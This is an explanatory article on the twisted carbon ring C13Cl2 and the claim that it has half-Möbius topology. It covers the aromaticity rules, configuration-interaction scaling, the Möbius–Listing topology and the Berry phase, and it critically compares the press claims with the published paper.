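# The half-Möbius molecule C13Cl2 and the quantum computing used to study it

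## Twisted orbitals, carbon rings and the March 2026 announcement

C13Cl2 is a synthetic molecule with a ring of thirteen carbon atoms, two of which are each bonded to a chlorine atom. So far it has existed only as single molecules on a salt-covered gold surface, a few degrees above absolute zero. A team from IBM and five universities built it there, took images of it, and argued that its electrons form a kind of ring that nobody had made before. In an ordinary ring molecule, the orbitals (the regions where electrons may be found) match up with themselves after one trip around the ring, while in a Möbius molecule they come back upside down. The team describes C13Cl2 as a case in between, with orbitals that turn by 90 degrees per lap, and calls it half-Möbius. Some of the supporting calculations ran on one of IBM's quantum computers, which is a large part of why the molecule made the news.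 Outside chemists have since questioned the name, but whether it fits doesn't depend on how much the quantum computer contributed.

### Who did what

*A molecule with half-Möbius topology*, by Rončević, Paschke and colleagues (2025), first appeared in July 2025 as a preprint, before peer review. *Science* accepted the paper on 27 January 2026 and published it under the same title on 5 March. In a press release that day, IBM (2026) called the work the first experimental observation of a half-Möbius electronic topology in a single molecule.

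The paper has thirteen authors. Igor Rončević, a theoretical chemist at the University of Manchester who also had an Oxford affiliation, and Leo Gross of IBM's Zurich laboratory conceived the project and wrote the first draft. Yueze Gao, at Oxford, synthesised the starting compound. Gross and two IBM colleagues, Leonard-Alexander Lieske and Florian Albrecht, turned it into C13Cl2 with the tip of a microscope and took the images. Rončević, Fabian Paschke of IBM and Lene Gödde of Oxford did the theory and the conventional calculations. Stefano Barison, Samuele Piccinelli, Alberto Baiardi and Ivano Tavernelli, all of IBM Quantum, did the quantum computations. The paper also lists ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne because Barison and Piccinelli had second affiliations there. The preprint lists no task for Jascha Repp, a physicist at the University of Regensburg, beyond the discussion and comments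 that all thirteen shared.

Eight of the thirteen authors were at IBM, which also builds the quantum computer. IBM staff did all of the microscopy and quantum computing. These ties are worth remembering when reading the press material, which is much bolder than the paper, but they don't make the chemistry wrong.

### p orbitals and the benzene ring

In benzene, six carbon atoms sit at the corners of a flat hexagon, and each one bonds to two other carbons and a hydrogen. Those bonds use three of each carbon's four bonding electrons. The fourth occupies a p orbital, which has one lobe above the ring and one below. The electron's wave function is positive in one lobe and negative in the other, like the crest and trough of a water wave. These signs are unrelated to electric charge. When lobes of the same sign on neighboring atoms overlap, electrons can spread over both atoms and their energy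 drops, whereas overlap between lobes of opposite sign raises the energy.

In benzene, all six upper lobes can have the same sign, so every p orbital overlaps well with both of its neighbours. Together the orbitals form a π system, whose six electrons are spread over the whole ring instead of being confined to particular bonds.

A simple model that Erich Hückel devised in the 1930s puts numbers on this. An electron in the π system behaves like a wave running around the ring, and the wave has to join up with itself after one lap. For a ring of $N$ atoms the allowed energies are

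$$E_k = \alpha + 2\beta\cos(2\pi k/N)$$

where $k$ is the number of wavelengths that fit around the ring, $\alpha$ is the energy of an electron in an isolated p orbital, and $\beta$ (a negative number) measures the strength of the coupling between neighbours. For benzene this gives one level at $\alpha+2\beta$, two at $\alpha+\beta$, two at $\alpha-\beta$ and one at $\alpha-2\beta$. Each level holds two electrons, so benzene's six fill the lowest three levels and their energies add up to $6\alpha+8\beta$. Three separate double bonds would give $6\alpha+6\beta$. The ring is more stable by $2\beta$ just for being a ring, and chemists call this extra stability aromaticity.

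### Counting electrons in flat and twisted rings

Waves running clockwise and anticlockwise have the same energy, so the levels come in pairs, except for the lowest, which is single. (In a ring with an even number of atoms, the highest level is also single, but it is normally empty.) The lowest level holds two electrons and each pair holds four, which is the origin of the Hückel rule that a flat ring with $4n+2$ π electrons (2, 6, 10 and so on) is aromatic.

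With $4n$ electrons, the last two go into a pair of levels that has room for four. The standard example is cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbons. As a square it would have a π energy of $4\alpha+4\beta$, the same as two separate double bonds, so being a ring does not lower its π energy. Chemists call such rings antiaromatic, and they tend to be very reactive. Aromatic and antiaromatic rings also differ magnetically. As the chemist Henry Rzepa of Imperial College London explains, the Hückel rule implies a diatropic ring current in aromatic molecules, and the $4n$ rule implies a current of the opposite kind (paratropic) in antiaromatic ones. To tell which they have, chemists often calculate the magnetic shielding at the centre of a ring and report it as the nucleus-independent chemical shift (NICS). They treat a clearly negative value as a sign of aromaticity.

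In 1964 Edgar Heilbronner asked what would happen if the row of p orbitals had a half twist, like a Möbius strip. After one trip around the ring, the upper lobe becomes the lower lobe, so a positive lobe must meet a negative one somewhere. IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, uses this feature in its definition of *Möbius aromaticity*, which requires a ring of orbitals with an odd number of out-of-phase overlaps.

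The wave now has to return with its sign reversed, so $k$ in the formula becomes $k+\tfrac{1}{2}$. The lone level at the bottom disappears, and the lowest levels form a pair like those above them. Electrons therefore fill the ring in fours, which reverses the rule for untwisted rings: a Möbius ring is aromatic with $4n$ electrons and antiaromatic with $4n+2$. In excited states, the two electron counts swap roles again.

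Neither rule covers a ring whose orbitals turn by only 90 degrees. Rončević, Paschke and colleagues (2026) state this in the *Science* version of *A molecule with half-Möbius topology* and list it among the consequences not yet explored.

### Singlets, triplets and mirror images

Square cyclobutadiene also shows why spin matters. Its last two electrons have two orbitals of equal energy available. They can occupy one each with their spins parallel, which is a triplet state. Their spins can also cancel, which makes a singlet, either closed-shell, with both electrons in the same orbital, or open-shell, with one in each. Real cyclobutadiene stretches from a square into a rectangle, which lowers the energy of one of the two orbitals, and both electrons pair up in it.

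Rončević and colleagues attribute the shape of C13Cl2 to a distortion like cyclobutadiene's, except that the ring twists out of its plane instead of stretching within it. In their account, the most stable state is the twisted singlet. The triplet is flat or nearly flat, and metastable, meaning that it lasts for a while and then decays.

A twisted molecule can be chiral, meaning that it cannot be superimposed on its mirror image, whereas a flat molecule is identical to its mirror image. The two mirror-image forms of a chiral molecule are called enantiomers. *The aromaticity of Pericyclic reaction transition states* illustrates chirality with helicenes, aromatic molecules whose rings crowd each other into a left-handed or right-handed spiral. The enantiomers of C13Cl2 are labelled P and M according to how the two carbon–chlorine bonds tilt out of the plane of the ring. Along the shorter arc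 of the ring from one chlorine to the other, the second bond is turned clockwise relative to the first in the P form and anticlockwise in the M form.

### Two neighbours or three

Everything so far has assumed one p orbital per carbon atom, which is right for benzene and wrong for most of C13Cl2.

A carbon atom has four orbitals to bond with, one s orbital and three p orbitals at right angles to one another. In benzene, each carbon uses its s orbital and two of its p orbitals to bond with its three neighbours (sp² hybridization). The remaining p orbital must be perpendicular to the plane of those bonds, so the molecule's geometry determines the direction of every p orbital in the π system.

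A carbon with two neighbours in a straight line uses the s orbital and one p orbital (sp), which leaves two. Both stand perpendicular to the line of the bonds and to each other, but nothing in the geometry settles how they point around that line. Call them $p_x$ and $p_y$. The combinations

$$p_1 = \cos\theta\,p_x + \sin\theta\,p_y, \qquad p_2 = -\sin\theta\,p_x + \cos\theta\,p_y$$

are an equally good pair for any angle $\theta$. Turning the pair changes nothing about the atom, in the same way that turning the grid on a map does not move any towns.

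C13Cl2 contains both sorts of carbon. The two bonded to chlorine, numbers 1 and 7, have three neighbours and one p orbital each. The other eleven have two neighbours and two p orbitals each. That makes 24 p orbitals with 24 electrons. If the ring is flat, thirteen of the orbitals are perpendicular to it and eleven lie in its plane. Both numbers are odd, so neither set matches $4n$ or $4n+2$.

The chlorines also divide the ring into two unequal arcs, one with six bonds (carbons 2 to 6) and one with seven (carbons 8 to 13). The direction of the p orbital is fixed at the two carbons bonded to chlorine. Rončević and colleagues point out that the geometry between these carbons permits orbitals that twist from atom to atom or orbitals that do not, and that only the behaviour of the electrons can favour one description over the other. The claim about the ring's topology is therefore less direct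 than it would be for a molecule whose atoms visibly trace out a Möbius strip.

### Möbius molecules and carbon rings before 2026

Molecules of that more literal sort took a long time to make. Heilbronner's idea needed a ring big enough to take the twist, around 20 atoms according to Chemistry World's *Making macrocycles with twisted topologies*, and rings that large are hard to make and flexible enough to untwist. In the meantime, chemists calculated candidates, including a twisted form of the nine-carbon ion C9H9⁺ in 1998. Ajami and colleagues reported the first Möbius aromatic hydrocarbon to be made in 2003, in *Synthesis of a Möbius aromatic hydrocarbon*. It has 16 π electrons, a $4n$ number. *A Mobius 16 pi-Electron System* describes two isomers of it, a colourless one with Hückel topology and a red one with Möbius topology. IUPAC's entry, whose text dates from 1994, still states that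 no examples are known in the ground state.

Another reason for the delay was that the twist adds very little stability. For a ring of 16 carbons with 16 π electrons, Hückel's model gives a bonding energy of 20.11 in units of $|\beta|$ if the ring is flat and 20.50 if it is a Möbius ring. But the half twist turns each p orbital by 11.25 degrees relative to the next, which multiplies every overlap by cos 11.25°, or 0.981, and lowers the Möbius energy to 20.11 as well. The two energies are exactly equal for every $4n$ ring of this kind with an evenly spread twist. Rončević and colleagues cite Heilbronner for the general result that a Möbius ring can at best equal a Hückel ring if only the π electrons are considered, and they attribute any extra stability to mixing with the ring's ordinary bonds. McKee, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *A Hückel Theory Perspective on Möbius Aromaticity*, re-examined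 Heilbronner's treatment and found only modest aromatic stabilisation even in larger rings, where the twist can spread out evenly. Chemists have nevertheless made more Möbius molecules, including a twisted belt of carbon hexagons in 2022 and rings with three half twists.

The other line of work behind C13Cl2 concerns cyclocarbons, which are rings made only of carbon. Each atom has two neighbours, so the ring has two complete π systems, one in its plane and one perpendicular to it, each with its own electron count. *Double aromaticity in monocyclic carbon, boron, and borocarbon rings* lists C6, C10 and C14 as doubly aromatic, and C8 and C12 as doubly antiaromatic.

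These rings are so reactive that nobody had isolated one and worked out its structure until 2019, when Kaiser and colleagues, including Gross and Harry Anderson of Oxford, made cyclo[18]carbon, a ring of 18 carbon atoms, on a surface. They found evidence that its bonds alternate between long and short, which prompted Rzepa to write a series of blog posts. He found that different methods of calculation gave conflicting results about this alternation.

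Rings with an odd number of atoms are less stable still. Albrecht, Rončević and colleagues reported the first in *The odd-number cyclo[13]carbon and its dimer, cyclo[26]carbon* (2024). They started from decachlorofluorene, which has thirteen carbons and ten chlorines, and removed the chlorines with a microscope tip. The resulting ring was kinked and had a triplet ground state. The same starting material gives C13Cl2 if the last two chlorines stay on and the carbons close into a single ring. Eight of the nine authors also co-wrote the half-Möbius paper.

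### Had anyone predicted it?

IBM announced that, to the scientists' knowledge, nobody had ever "synthesized, observed, or even formally predicted" a molecule with this topology. *Quantum simulates properties of the first-ever half-Möbius molecule*, on IBM's research blog, omitted that qualifier and described a form of quantum matter that "had not even been conjectured before". Scientific American's *IBM scientists unveil the first ever “half-Möbius” molecule* likewise said that no one had even imagined it as a theoretical possibility.

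In the scientific paper, Rončević and colleagues are more careful, noting that two chemists had already proposed cyclic C11H2 and C13H2 and discussed their possible Möbius aromaticity. They cite Martín-Santamaría and Rzepa (2000), *Double aromaticity and anti-aromaticity in small carbon rings*, a two-page communication mainly about bare rings such as C10, C12 and C14. The proposed C13H2 differs from C13Cl2 in having hydrogen in place of chlorine and in where those atoms attach to the ring. The hydrogens are two bonds apart on the short side of the ring and eleven on the long side, while the chlorines in C13Cl2 are six and seven bonds apart. Rončević and colleagues found that arcs of similar length helped to stabilise the twisted singlet.

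The Imperial group's companion paper from seven weeks earlier starts from allene, a chain of three carbons joined by two double bonds. The middle carbon has two neighbours and so two p orbitals at right angles. One bonds to the left and the other to the right, so the groups at the two ends of the chain sit at 90 degrees to each other. Closing such a unit into a ring partly flattens it. Martín-Santamaría, Lavan and Rzepa (2000), in *Möbius aromatics arising from a CCC ring component*, calculated that a twist of 47 to 50 degrees survives in a seven-membered ring, and argued that this twist gives the π system of the whole ring a Möbius topology. They also ran calculations on a series of such rings, many of them chiral, and found aromatic NICS values for several with $4n$ electrons.

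A good part of the idea was in print by 2000. A stretch of carbon with an even number of bonds, such as a short arc of two, tends to set the orbitals at its two ends at right angles, and a ring containing one can be twisted and chiral. The six-bond arc of C13Cl2, where Rončević and colleagues locate the twist, is a longer stretch of the same kind. Treating this as a topology of its own, with a quarter turn per lap, does seem to be new. Rzepa would have the best claim to priority but did not make one. In a March 2026 post, *The first “half-Möbius” molecule*, Rzepa called the concept quite new and thought-provoking, then questioned whether it fits the molecule. IBM's statement is defensible if it refers to the 90-degree classification, but the blog's version could easily mislead readers into thinking that nobody had thought of twisted rings like this one.

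### How chemists compute electrons

Hückel's model leaves out the repulsion between electrons, and accounting for it is most of the work in computational chemistry. The simplest serious method, Hartree–Fock, treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others. It produces a single determinant, which is one particular assignment of electrons to orbitals. Piccinelli, Barison and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring pathways towards quantum advantage in quantum chemistry*, represent a determinant as a string with one digit per spin orbital, 1 if it is occupied and 0 if it is empty. Each ordinary orbital counts as two spin orbitals, one for each direction of spin.

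Electrons avoid one another in ways that an average field cannot capture, so the true wave function is a weighted sum of many determinants. In benzene, one determinant has most of the weight, and Hartree–Fock is a decent starting point. In square cyclobutadiene, no single determinant dominates, because the last two electrons can go into either of two orbitals of equal energy. Such a state is called multireference, and methods that start from a single determinant can give badly wrong results for it. *The first “half-Möbius” molecule* traces the same problem in C13Cl2 to the same cause, orbitals of equal energy.

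The exact answer for a given set of orbitals comes from including every possible determinant, a method called full configuration interaction. The number of determinants is easy to work out. *Using CIPSI nodes in diffusion Monte Carlo* (2016) gives it as the number of ways to place the spin-up electrons times the number of ways to place the spin-down ones:

$$\binom{m}{n_\uparrow}\times\binom{m}{n_\downarrow}$$

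for $m$ orbitals. In practice chemists pick an active space, written $(n,m)$, of $n$ electrons in $m$ orbitals, and apply the full treatment only to those. The lower orbitals stay full and the higher ones stay empty. For singlets the formula gives these numbers:

| Active space | Determinants | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| (6,6) | 400 | The π system of benzene |
| (12,12) | 853,776 | The main conventional calculations on C13Cl2 |
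| (20,20) | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 40 spin orbitals |
| (24,24) | 7.3 × 10¹² | Every carbon p orbital in C13Cl2 |
| (32,36) | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | The 72-qubit calculation on C13Cl2 |

At these sizes, adding one electron and one orbital multiplies the total number of determinants by nearly four. Doubling a computer's power is not enough to handle that increase, a point Rončević made to Gizmodo. The number of orbitals matters as much as the number of electrons. *Ab initio Calculations of Optical Properties of Clusters* (2016) reaches about 10¹² determinants for a molecule of two boron atoms, with ten electrons, because the calculation allows them so many orbitals.

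Sources differ on the practical limit for exact calculations. Piccinelli and colleagues call (12,12) close to the upper end of what is routine, and put the limit at about 40 spin orbitals, or 10¹¹ determinants. Rončević, in IBM's press release, said that chemists could model 16 electrons exactly a decade ago and can manage 18 today. The records are higher. *Cluster decomposition of full configuration interaction wave functions* (2017) already gave 20 electrons in 20 orbitals as the largest to date. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024), in *Go Green*, discuss an exact calculation by Gao and colleagues with 26 electrons in 23 orbitals and 1.3 trillion determinants. *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2025) reports a calculation on a magnesium atom with more than 10¹⁵ determinants, which took under 8.6 hours on 1,500 computing nodes. That is 10,000 times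 the limit that Piccinelli and colleagues give in their later paper. But (32,36) is more than 50,000 times larger than the magnesium calculation, so solving it exactly was not feasible.

Loos and colleagues brought up the trillion-determinant calculation to show that it was mostly unnecessary. Only a tiny fraction of the determinants contribute noticeably to the energy, and a method that picks out the important ones came within about a millionth of a hartree (the atomic unit of energy) of the full result with far less computation. Such methods, known as selected configuration interaction, run on ordinary computers. SqDRIFT, the algorithm IBM used for C13Cl2, also works with a selection of determinants, but a quantum processor proposes them.

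## What a 90-degree twist means mathematically

If you cut a loop of ribbon, twist one end and glue the ends back together, they match up only if the twist is a multiple of 180 degrees. After a 90-degree twist, one end stands upright and the other lies flat. A ring with one p orbital per atom, such as benzene, has the same limitation and cannot be half-Möbius, because a p orbital turned by 90 degrees is a different orbital, at right angles to the first.

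A carbon atom with two neighbours has two p orbitals. Seen along the bonds, they form a cross with four arms, which matches up with itself after a 90-degree turn. Scientific American explained the new topology with a loop whose cross-section has this shape. If you cut the loop in one place, turn one end by 90 degrees and glue the ends back together, an ant walking along one of the arms needs four trips around the loop to return to its starting point.

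In the molecule, the arms stand for the positive and negative lobes of the two p orbitals. Wang, Nasibullin and colleagues (2026) set out this description in *The topology of the magnetically induced ring current of C13Cl2*, though they dispute that the molecule needs it. After one lap, the positive lobe of the vertical p orbital moves to the position of the horizontal orbital's positive lobe. After two laps, it is where the vertical orbital's negative lobe started, and after four it returns to its original position.

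### Counting laps and edges

Rončević and colleagues take their notation from generalized Möbius–Listing bodies, a family of twisted shapes. Gielis and Tavkhelidze (2019), in *The general case of cutting of GML surfaces and bodies*, write such a body as $GML_m^n$. The lower index $m$ is the symmetry of the cross-section, which is 2 for a flat ribbon and 4 for a square bar or a cross. The upper index $n$ is the number of twists, each one $m$-th of a full turn. At angle $\theta$ around the loop, the cross-section has turned by $n\theta/m$, so over a full lap it turns by $360° \times n/m$. Rončević and colleagues use a positive $n$ for a right-handed thread and a negative $n$ for a left-handed one.

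Gielis and Tavkhelidze also work out how many colours you could use to paint such a body if you apply each colour without lifting the brush or crossing a rib. The answer is the greatest common divisor of $m$ and $n$, or $m$ if there is no twist. A square bar takes four colours with no twist, two with a half turn, and one with a quarter turn. The number of separate edges follows the same rule, and dividing $m$ by that number gives the number of laps each edge makes before it closes.

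| Body | Turn per lap | Edges | Laps to return | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $GML_2^0$ | 0° | 2 | 1 | Hückel: the π system of benzene |
| $GML_4^0$ | 0° | 4 | 1 | Hückel: the two π systems of a cyclocarbon |
| $GML_2^1$ | 180° | 1 | 2 | Möbius: the hydrocarbon reported in 2003 |
| $GML_4^2$ | 180° | 2 | 2 | Möbius: a hypothetical twisted cyclocarbon |
| $GML_4^{\pm1}$ | 90° | 1 | 4 | Half-Möbius: proposed for singlet C13Cl2 |

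The name can be confusing, since a half-Möbius ring has half the twist of a Möbius ring and needs twice as many laps.

### How the 90 degrees divide in C13Cl2

The atomic skeleton twists by far less than 90 degrees. Rončević and colleagues calculated that on the salt surface the singlet's two carbon–chlorine bonds tilt out of the ring's plane in opposite directions, by 15.2 and 9.5 degrees. The sum, 24.7 degrees, is the structural twist $\varphi$. For an isolated molecule, they calculated a twist of 24.3 degrees.

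The rest of the 90 degrees comes from the orbitals. In the P form, the p orbital on carbon 7 points 24.7 degrees further clockwise than the single p orbital on carbon 1, at the other end of the six-bond segment. Suppose a cross starts on carbon 1 with one bar along that atom's p orbital and moves along the segment to carbon 7. There are two short ways for it to line up with the p orbital there. It can turn 24.7 degrees clockwise, which puts the same bar along carbon 7's p orbital, or 65.3 degrees anticlockwise, which puts the other bar there.

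Rončević and colleagues choose the 65.3-degree turn because the segment has an even number of bonds. As in allene, the p orbitals at its two ends therefore couple with different π systems. In a free chain the two ends sit at right angles and the cross does not need to turn. In C13Cl2 the ring holds the two ends much closer to parallel, so the cross has to turn through the remaining $90° - \varphi$.

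The walk back along the seven-bond segment is simpler because, with an odd number of bonds, both ends couple with the same π system and the cross follows the atoms. The p orbital has to turn 24.7 degrees anticlockwise to return to its original direction on carbon 1. The full lap is therefore 65.3 + 24.7 = 90 degrees anticlockwise. If the turning is spread evenly within each segment, it is about 11 degrees per bond in the six-bond segment and 3.5 in the seven-bond segment.

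As a result, the P molecule, whose atoms twist clockwise along the shorter arc, has a left-handed basis ($GML_4^{-1}$), while the M molecule has a right-handed one. But Rončević and colleagues note that in an isomer whose shorter arc had an odd number of bonds, the P form would have a right-handed basis.

The atoms make no net turn in a lap, because the 24.7 degrees clockwise on the way out cancel the 24.7 degrees anticlockwise on the way back. The total is 90 degrees whatever the value of $\varphi$, so a more strongly twisted molecule would not be any more half-Möbius. In C13H2, the version with hydrogen in place of chlorine, the calculated twist is 40.2 degrees, so the two segments would contribute 49.8 and 40.2 degrees, again making 90. The 90 degrees comes from the assumption that the two bars swap roles in the six-bond segment, not from a measurement or a calculation of the structure.

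For the same reason, the quarter turn can't fade gradually as the molecule flattens, but has to stop applying at some point. Rončević and colleagues assign no twist to the triplet, even though the calculated triplet on salt is not perfectly flat ($\varphi$ is 2.0 degrees). A small structural twist is evidently not enough for them to call a molecule half-Möbius, and its electrons must also be in the right arrangement.

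### One path instead of two loops

The out-of-plane and in-plane p orbitals connect into two separate loops in the flat molecule but into a single path in the half-Möbius description.

The path starts at the p orbital of carbon 1 and runs through carbons 2 to 6. It then skips carbon 7, whose only p orbital belongs to the other π system in that segment. It continues from carbon 8 to carbon 13, skips carbon 1, and passes through carbons 2 to 6 again on the other set of p orbitals. This time it includes carbon 7, and it returns to carbon 1 through carbons 8 to 13. In two laps the path visits each of the 24 p orbitals once. Rončević and colleagues likewise describe the singlets as having a single helical π system of 24 electrons.

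The two skips are a weak point. A loop with a cross-shaped section has four arms all the way round, but the molecule has only two at carbons 1 and 7. To get past these atoms, an electron has to go directly from carbon 6 to carbon 8, or from carbon 13 to carbon 2. In the 2025 preprint, Rončević and colleagues acknowledge that the π system is partly interrupted there, but argue that it can continue through hyperconjugation, the mixing of π orbitals with neighbouring ordinary bonds. The single path depends on this connection, which their simplest model sets, by choice, at a tenth of the strength of the connection between adjacent atoms.

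### The boundary condition

The preprint's mathematical notes treated the ring as if it had one wave function. The 2026 supplement has a better version, which gives the wave function two components at each point, $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$, one for each p orbital. In a half-Möbius ring, one lap multiplies this pair by the matrix

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that $(\psi_A, \psi_B)$ becomes $(\psi_B, -\psi_A)$. This is the formula for turning a pair of p orbitals by an angle $\theta$, with $\theta$ set to 90 degrees. A second lap turns $(\psi_B, -\psi_A)$ into $(-\psi_A, -\psi_B)$, which is the original pair with its sign reversed. Two more laps reverse the sign again. In matrix form,

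$$U^2 = -I, \qquad U^4 = I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it was. A Möbius ring changes sign after one lap and a half-Möbius ring after two.

A standard textbook problem shows how such a condition affects an electron. Let a particle of mass $M$ move freely around a circle of radius $r$, with $s$ as its position in radians. Its possible states are

$$\psi_n(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{ins}, \qquad E_n = \frac{n^2\hbar^2}{2Mr^2}, \qquad L_z = n\hbar$$

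where $E_n$ is the energy and $L_z$ is the angular momentum around the axis of the ring. The number $n$ counts the wavelengths in one lap, as $k$ did in Hückel's formula, and its sign gives the direction of travel. On an ordinary ring the wave has to match itself after one lap, so $e^{2\pi in} = 1$ and $n$ must be a whole number.

Rončević and colleagues require the wave to match itself after four laps. The condition is then $e^{8\pi in} = 1$, and they obtain every multiple of a quarter:

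$$n = 0,\ \pm\tfrac14,\ \pm\tfrac12,\ \pm\tfrac34,\ \pm1,\ \ldots$$

This list is too long for a half-Möbius ring. A wave that repeats after every lap also repeats after every fourth lap, so the condition lets in the whole numbers that belong to a Hückel ring. It lets in $\pm\tfrac12$ and $\pm\tfrac32$ as well, which belong to a Möbius ring. But the matrix $U$ also demands a change of sign after two laps, which means $e^{4\pi in} = -1$. For this to hold, $4n$ must be an odd number, and only the odd quarters are left:

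$$n = \pm\tfrac14,\ \pm\tfrac34,\ \pm\tfrac54,\ \ldots$$

The matrix gives the same answer more directly. Its eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$, and setting $e^{2\pi in}$ equal to them gives only odd multiples of $1/4$ for $n$.

In the preprint, Rončević and colleagues conjectured that the molecule could have integer, half-integer and quarter-integer angular momentum. In the 2026 supplement, they don't derive the shorter list, but they warn that the one-component calculation may be an "(overly) simplistic representation" of half-Möbius topology and refer readers to the matrix version.

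Because $n = 0$ is missing from the shorter list, an ideal half-Möbius ring has no single lowest level. Its levels come in pairs that hold four electrons each. With 24 electrons it would have six full pairs, like a Möbius ring of twice the length, and by the usual Möbius rule it should be strongly aromatic. Rončević and colleagues find that the singlet does not closely follow that rule and that its aromaticity is weak at best. The two weak links in the path may be part of the reason, since an ideal ring has none.

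### The Berry phase and a quarter of a flux quantum

When a quantum state goes slowly around a closed loop, it can come back multiplied by a factor $e^{i\gamma}$, where $\gamma$, the Berry phase, depends only on the path and not on how long the trip took. A change of sign corresponds to $\gamma = \pi$, so chemists and physicists assign a Berry phase of $\pi$ to a Möbius ring. Rončević and colleagues generalize this to $\gamma = 2\pi n/m$ for any Möbius–Listing body, where $n$ is again the number of twists. This gives $\pi/2$ for the molecule's quarter turn.

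A magnetic field can produce the same phases in a ring that isn't twisted at all. If a magnetic flux $\Phi$ passes through the hole, an electron travelling around it picks up a phase

$$\gamma = 2\pi\,\frac{\Phi}{\Phi_0}, \qquad \Phi_0 = \frac{h}{e}$$

where $\Phi_0$ is the flux quantum, $h$ is Planck's constant and $e$ is the charge of the electron. This is the Aharonov–Bohm effect. Half a flux quantum gives a phase of $\pi$, as in a Möbius ring, and a quarter gives $\pi/2$.

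Putting a quarter of a flux quantum through a ring this small would take an enormous magnetic field. A footnote in the preprint gives the field as about 1,100 tesla, based on a radius of 5.5 ångströms, which appears to be the diameter. The thirteen bond lengths in the 2026 supplement add up to about 17.3 ångströms, so the radius is about 2.75 ångströms and the field would be more than 4,000 tesla. The later version omits the footnote. Nobody applied such a field to the molecule, and the figure only expresses the twist in other units.

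A bigger problem with the analogy than the arithmetic is that flux through a ring gives clockwise and anticlockwise waves different energies. With a quarter of a flux quantum, the allowed values of $n$ are either $\tfrac14, -\tfrac34, \tfrac54$ and so on, or the same values with opposite signs, depending on the direction of the field, so the lowest state travels in only one direction. The two eigenvalues of the matrix $U$ correspond to phases of $+\pi/2$ and $-\pi/2$, so $U$ produces both sets together. Each wave therefore has a partner with the same energy that travels the other way, and their currents cancel when both are full.

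Using the one-component model, Rončević and colleagues inferred in the preprint that a half-Möbius ring breaks time-reversal symmetry, meaning that its physics would look different if all motion ran backwards. They also suggested that currents might flow around the ring without any applied voltage. Unlike a magnetic field, however, a twist described by a matrix of real numbers does not break that symmetry. The 2026 supplement leaves out this part of the preprint's argument.

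It also adds two reservations about the Berry phase. First, the phase is only well defined if a wave can interfere with itself after the trip, and Rončević and colleagues point out that in a half-Möbius ring this takes two laps. After one lap, an electron that started in one p orbital is in the other, at right angles to the first, and the two don't overlap, so there is no interference. After two laps the overlap is complete and the phase is $\pi$, so the figure of $\pi/2$ comes from dividing by two. Second, in real rings the two π systems also couple with each other from atom to atom. They write that the practical meaning of the phase for such molecules remains to be explored.

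The abstracts reflect the change. The 2025 version described the boundary condition as "implying a Berry phase of π/2", while the published version says a quasiparticle on such a ring "could be interpreted as carrying" one. Piccinelli and colleagues use the same cautious wording in their follow-up paper. The quarter turn in the basis doesn't depend on the Berry phase interpretation.

### The tight-binding model

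To connect the twist with energies, Rončević and colleagues use a tight-binding model, which is Hückel's method with the directions of the orbitals included. Two p orbitals on neighbouring atoms couple with strength

$$t = t_0 \cos\omega$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between them and $t_0$ is the coupling of two parallel orbitals. It is the same cosine that cancels the advantage of an ordinary Möbius ring. Orbitals at right angles do not couple, which is why a flat ring has two separate π systems.

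The supplement adds three more parameters. The first is the connection that skips carbons 1 and 7, fixed at $0.1t_0$. The second is the alternation between stronger and weaker bonds in the seven-bond segment, for which Rončević and colleagues tried differences of 0, 10 and 20 percent from the average coupling. The third is an energy penalty for bending the chlorines out of the plane, set at 0, $t_0/2$ or $t_0$. Of the nine combinations of the last two, they chose 10 percent and $t_0$ because it agreed well with their multireference calculations.

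The model's twist angle was fitted to those calculations, so it does not independently support them. In all nine combinations, though, promoting an electron to the next orbital made the flat ring the most stable. Because the model ignores spin, this result applies equally to an open-shell singlet and to the triplet. Explaining why the singlet twists requires the more complete calculations.

The model also takes a basis as an input, and Rončević and colleagues use the untwisted $GML_4^0$ basis for a flat ring and the half-Möbius basis for a tilted one. The choice should not affect the energies if the model includes every coupling. When a pair of p orbitals turns rigidly by $\omega$ relative to its neighbours, the couplings between the two sets are $t_0\sin\omega$ and $-t_0\sin\omega$, which exactly compensate for the cosine factor that weakens the couplings within each set. The equations in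 the supplement give both cross-couplings the same sign, which may just be loose notation. Taken literally, they would make the energies depend on the choice of basis, and using the twisted basis would then be an assumption about the physics.

The same caution applies to the orbitals. According to the preprint, the model reproduces the microscope image and the multireference results if one assumes a half-Möbius basis. This agreement shows that the half-Möbius picture is workable, but it is much weaker evidence that the picture is needed to describe the molecule.

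### If the basis is a free choice, what is twisted?

Rončević and colleagues accept that the choice of basis is arbitrary on the eleven carbons with two neighbours. One could draw the axes with no twist, a quarter turn per lap or three quarters of a turn, and the molecule would be the same. Wang and colleagues also find it complicated to define a local direction for the p orbitals of C13Cl2. This raises the question of how the twist could be a property of the molecule.

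Part of the answer is that molecular orbitals have a shape that does not depend on the axes. At each atom, an orbital is some mixture of $p_x$ and $p_y$, which one can draw as an arrow. If the arrows on successive atoms point in different directions, the orbital winds around the chain. *Helical orbitals in electrical uni-directional molecular motors* (2025) measures this with the cross product of neighbouring arrows. For the orbitals of a cumulene, a carbon chain held together by consecutive double bonds, the result simplifies to

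$$h = r^2 \sin\chi\cos\chi\,\sin k$$

where $r$ sets the size of the arrows, $k$ is the wavenumber along the chain and $\chi$ describes how evenly the orbital is split between the two directions. A straight orbital has $\chi = 0$ or 90 degrees, and $h$ is zero. Turning all the axes together has no effect on $h$.

Not every carbon chain has to have helical orbitals. In allene, the three-carbon chain, the relevant orbitals come in pairs of equal energy, and *Riemannian Trust Region Method for Minimization of Fourth Central Moment* (2023) notes that perpendicular straight orbitals or helical ones can represent the electrons equally well. But attaching a group to each end can lower the symmetry enough to make the helical form obligatory. *Helical orbitals and circular currents in linear carbon wires* (Garner, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes cumulenes with an odd number of carbons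 and a substituent at each end as having helical π orbitals. The six-bond segment of C13Cl2, which has seven carbons counting both ends, is a bent chain of this type, and the tilted chlorines lower its symmetry, so its helical orbitals are unsurprising.

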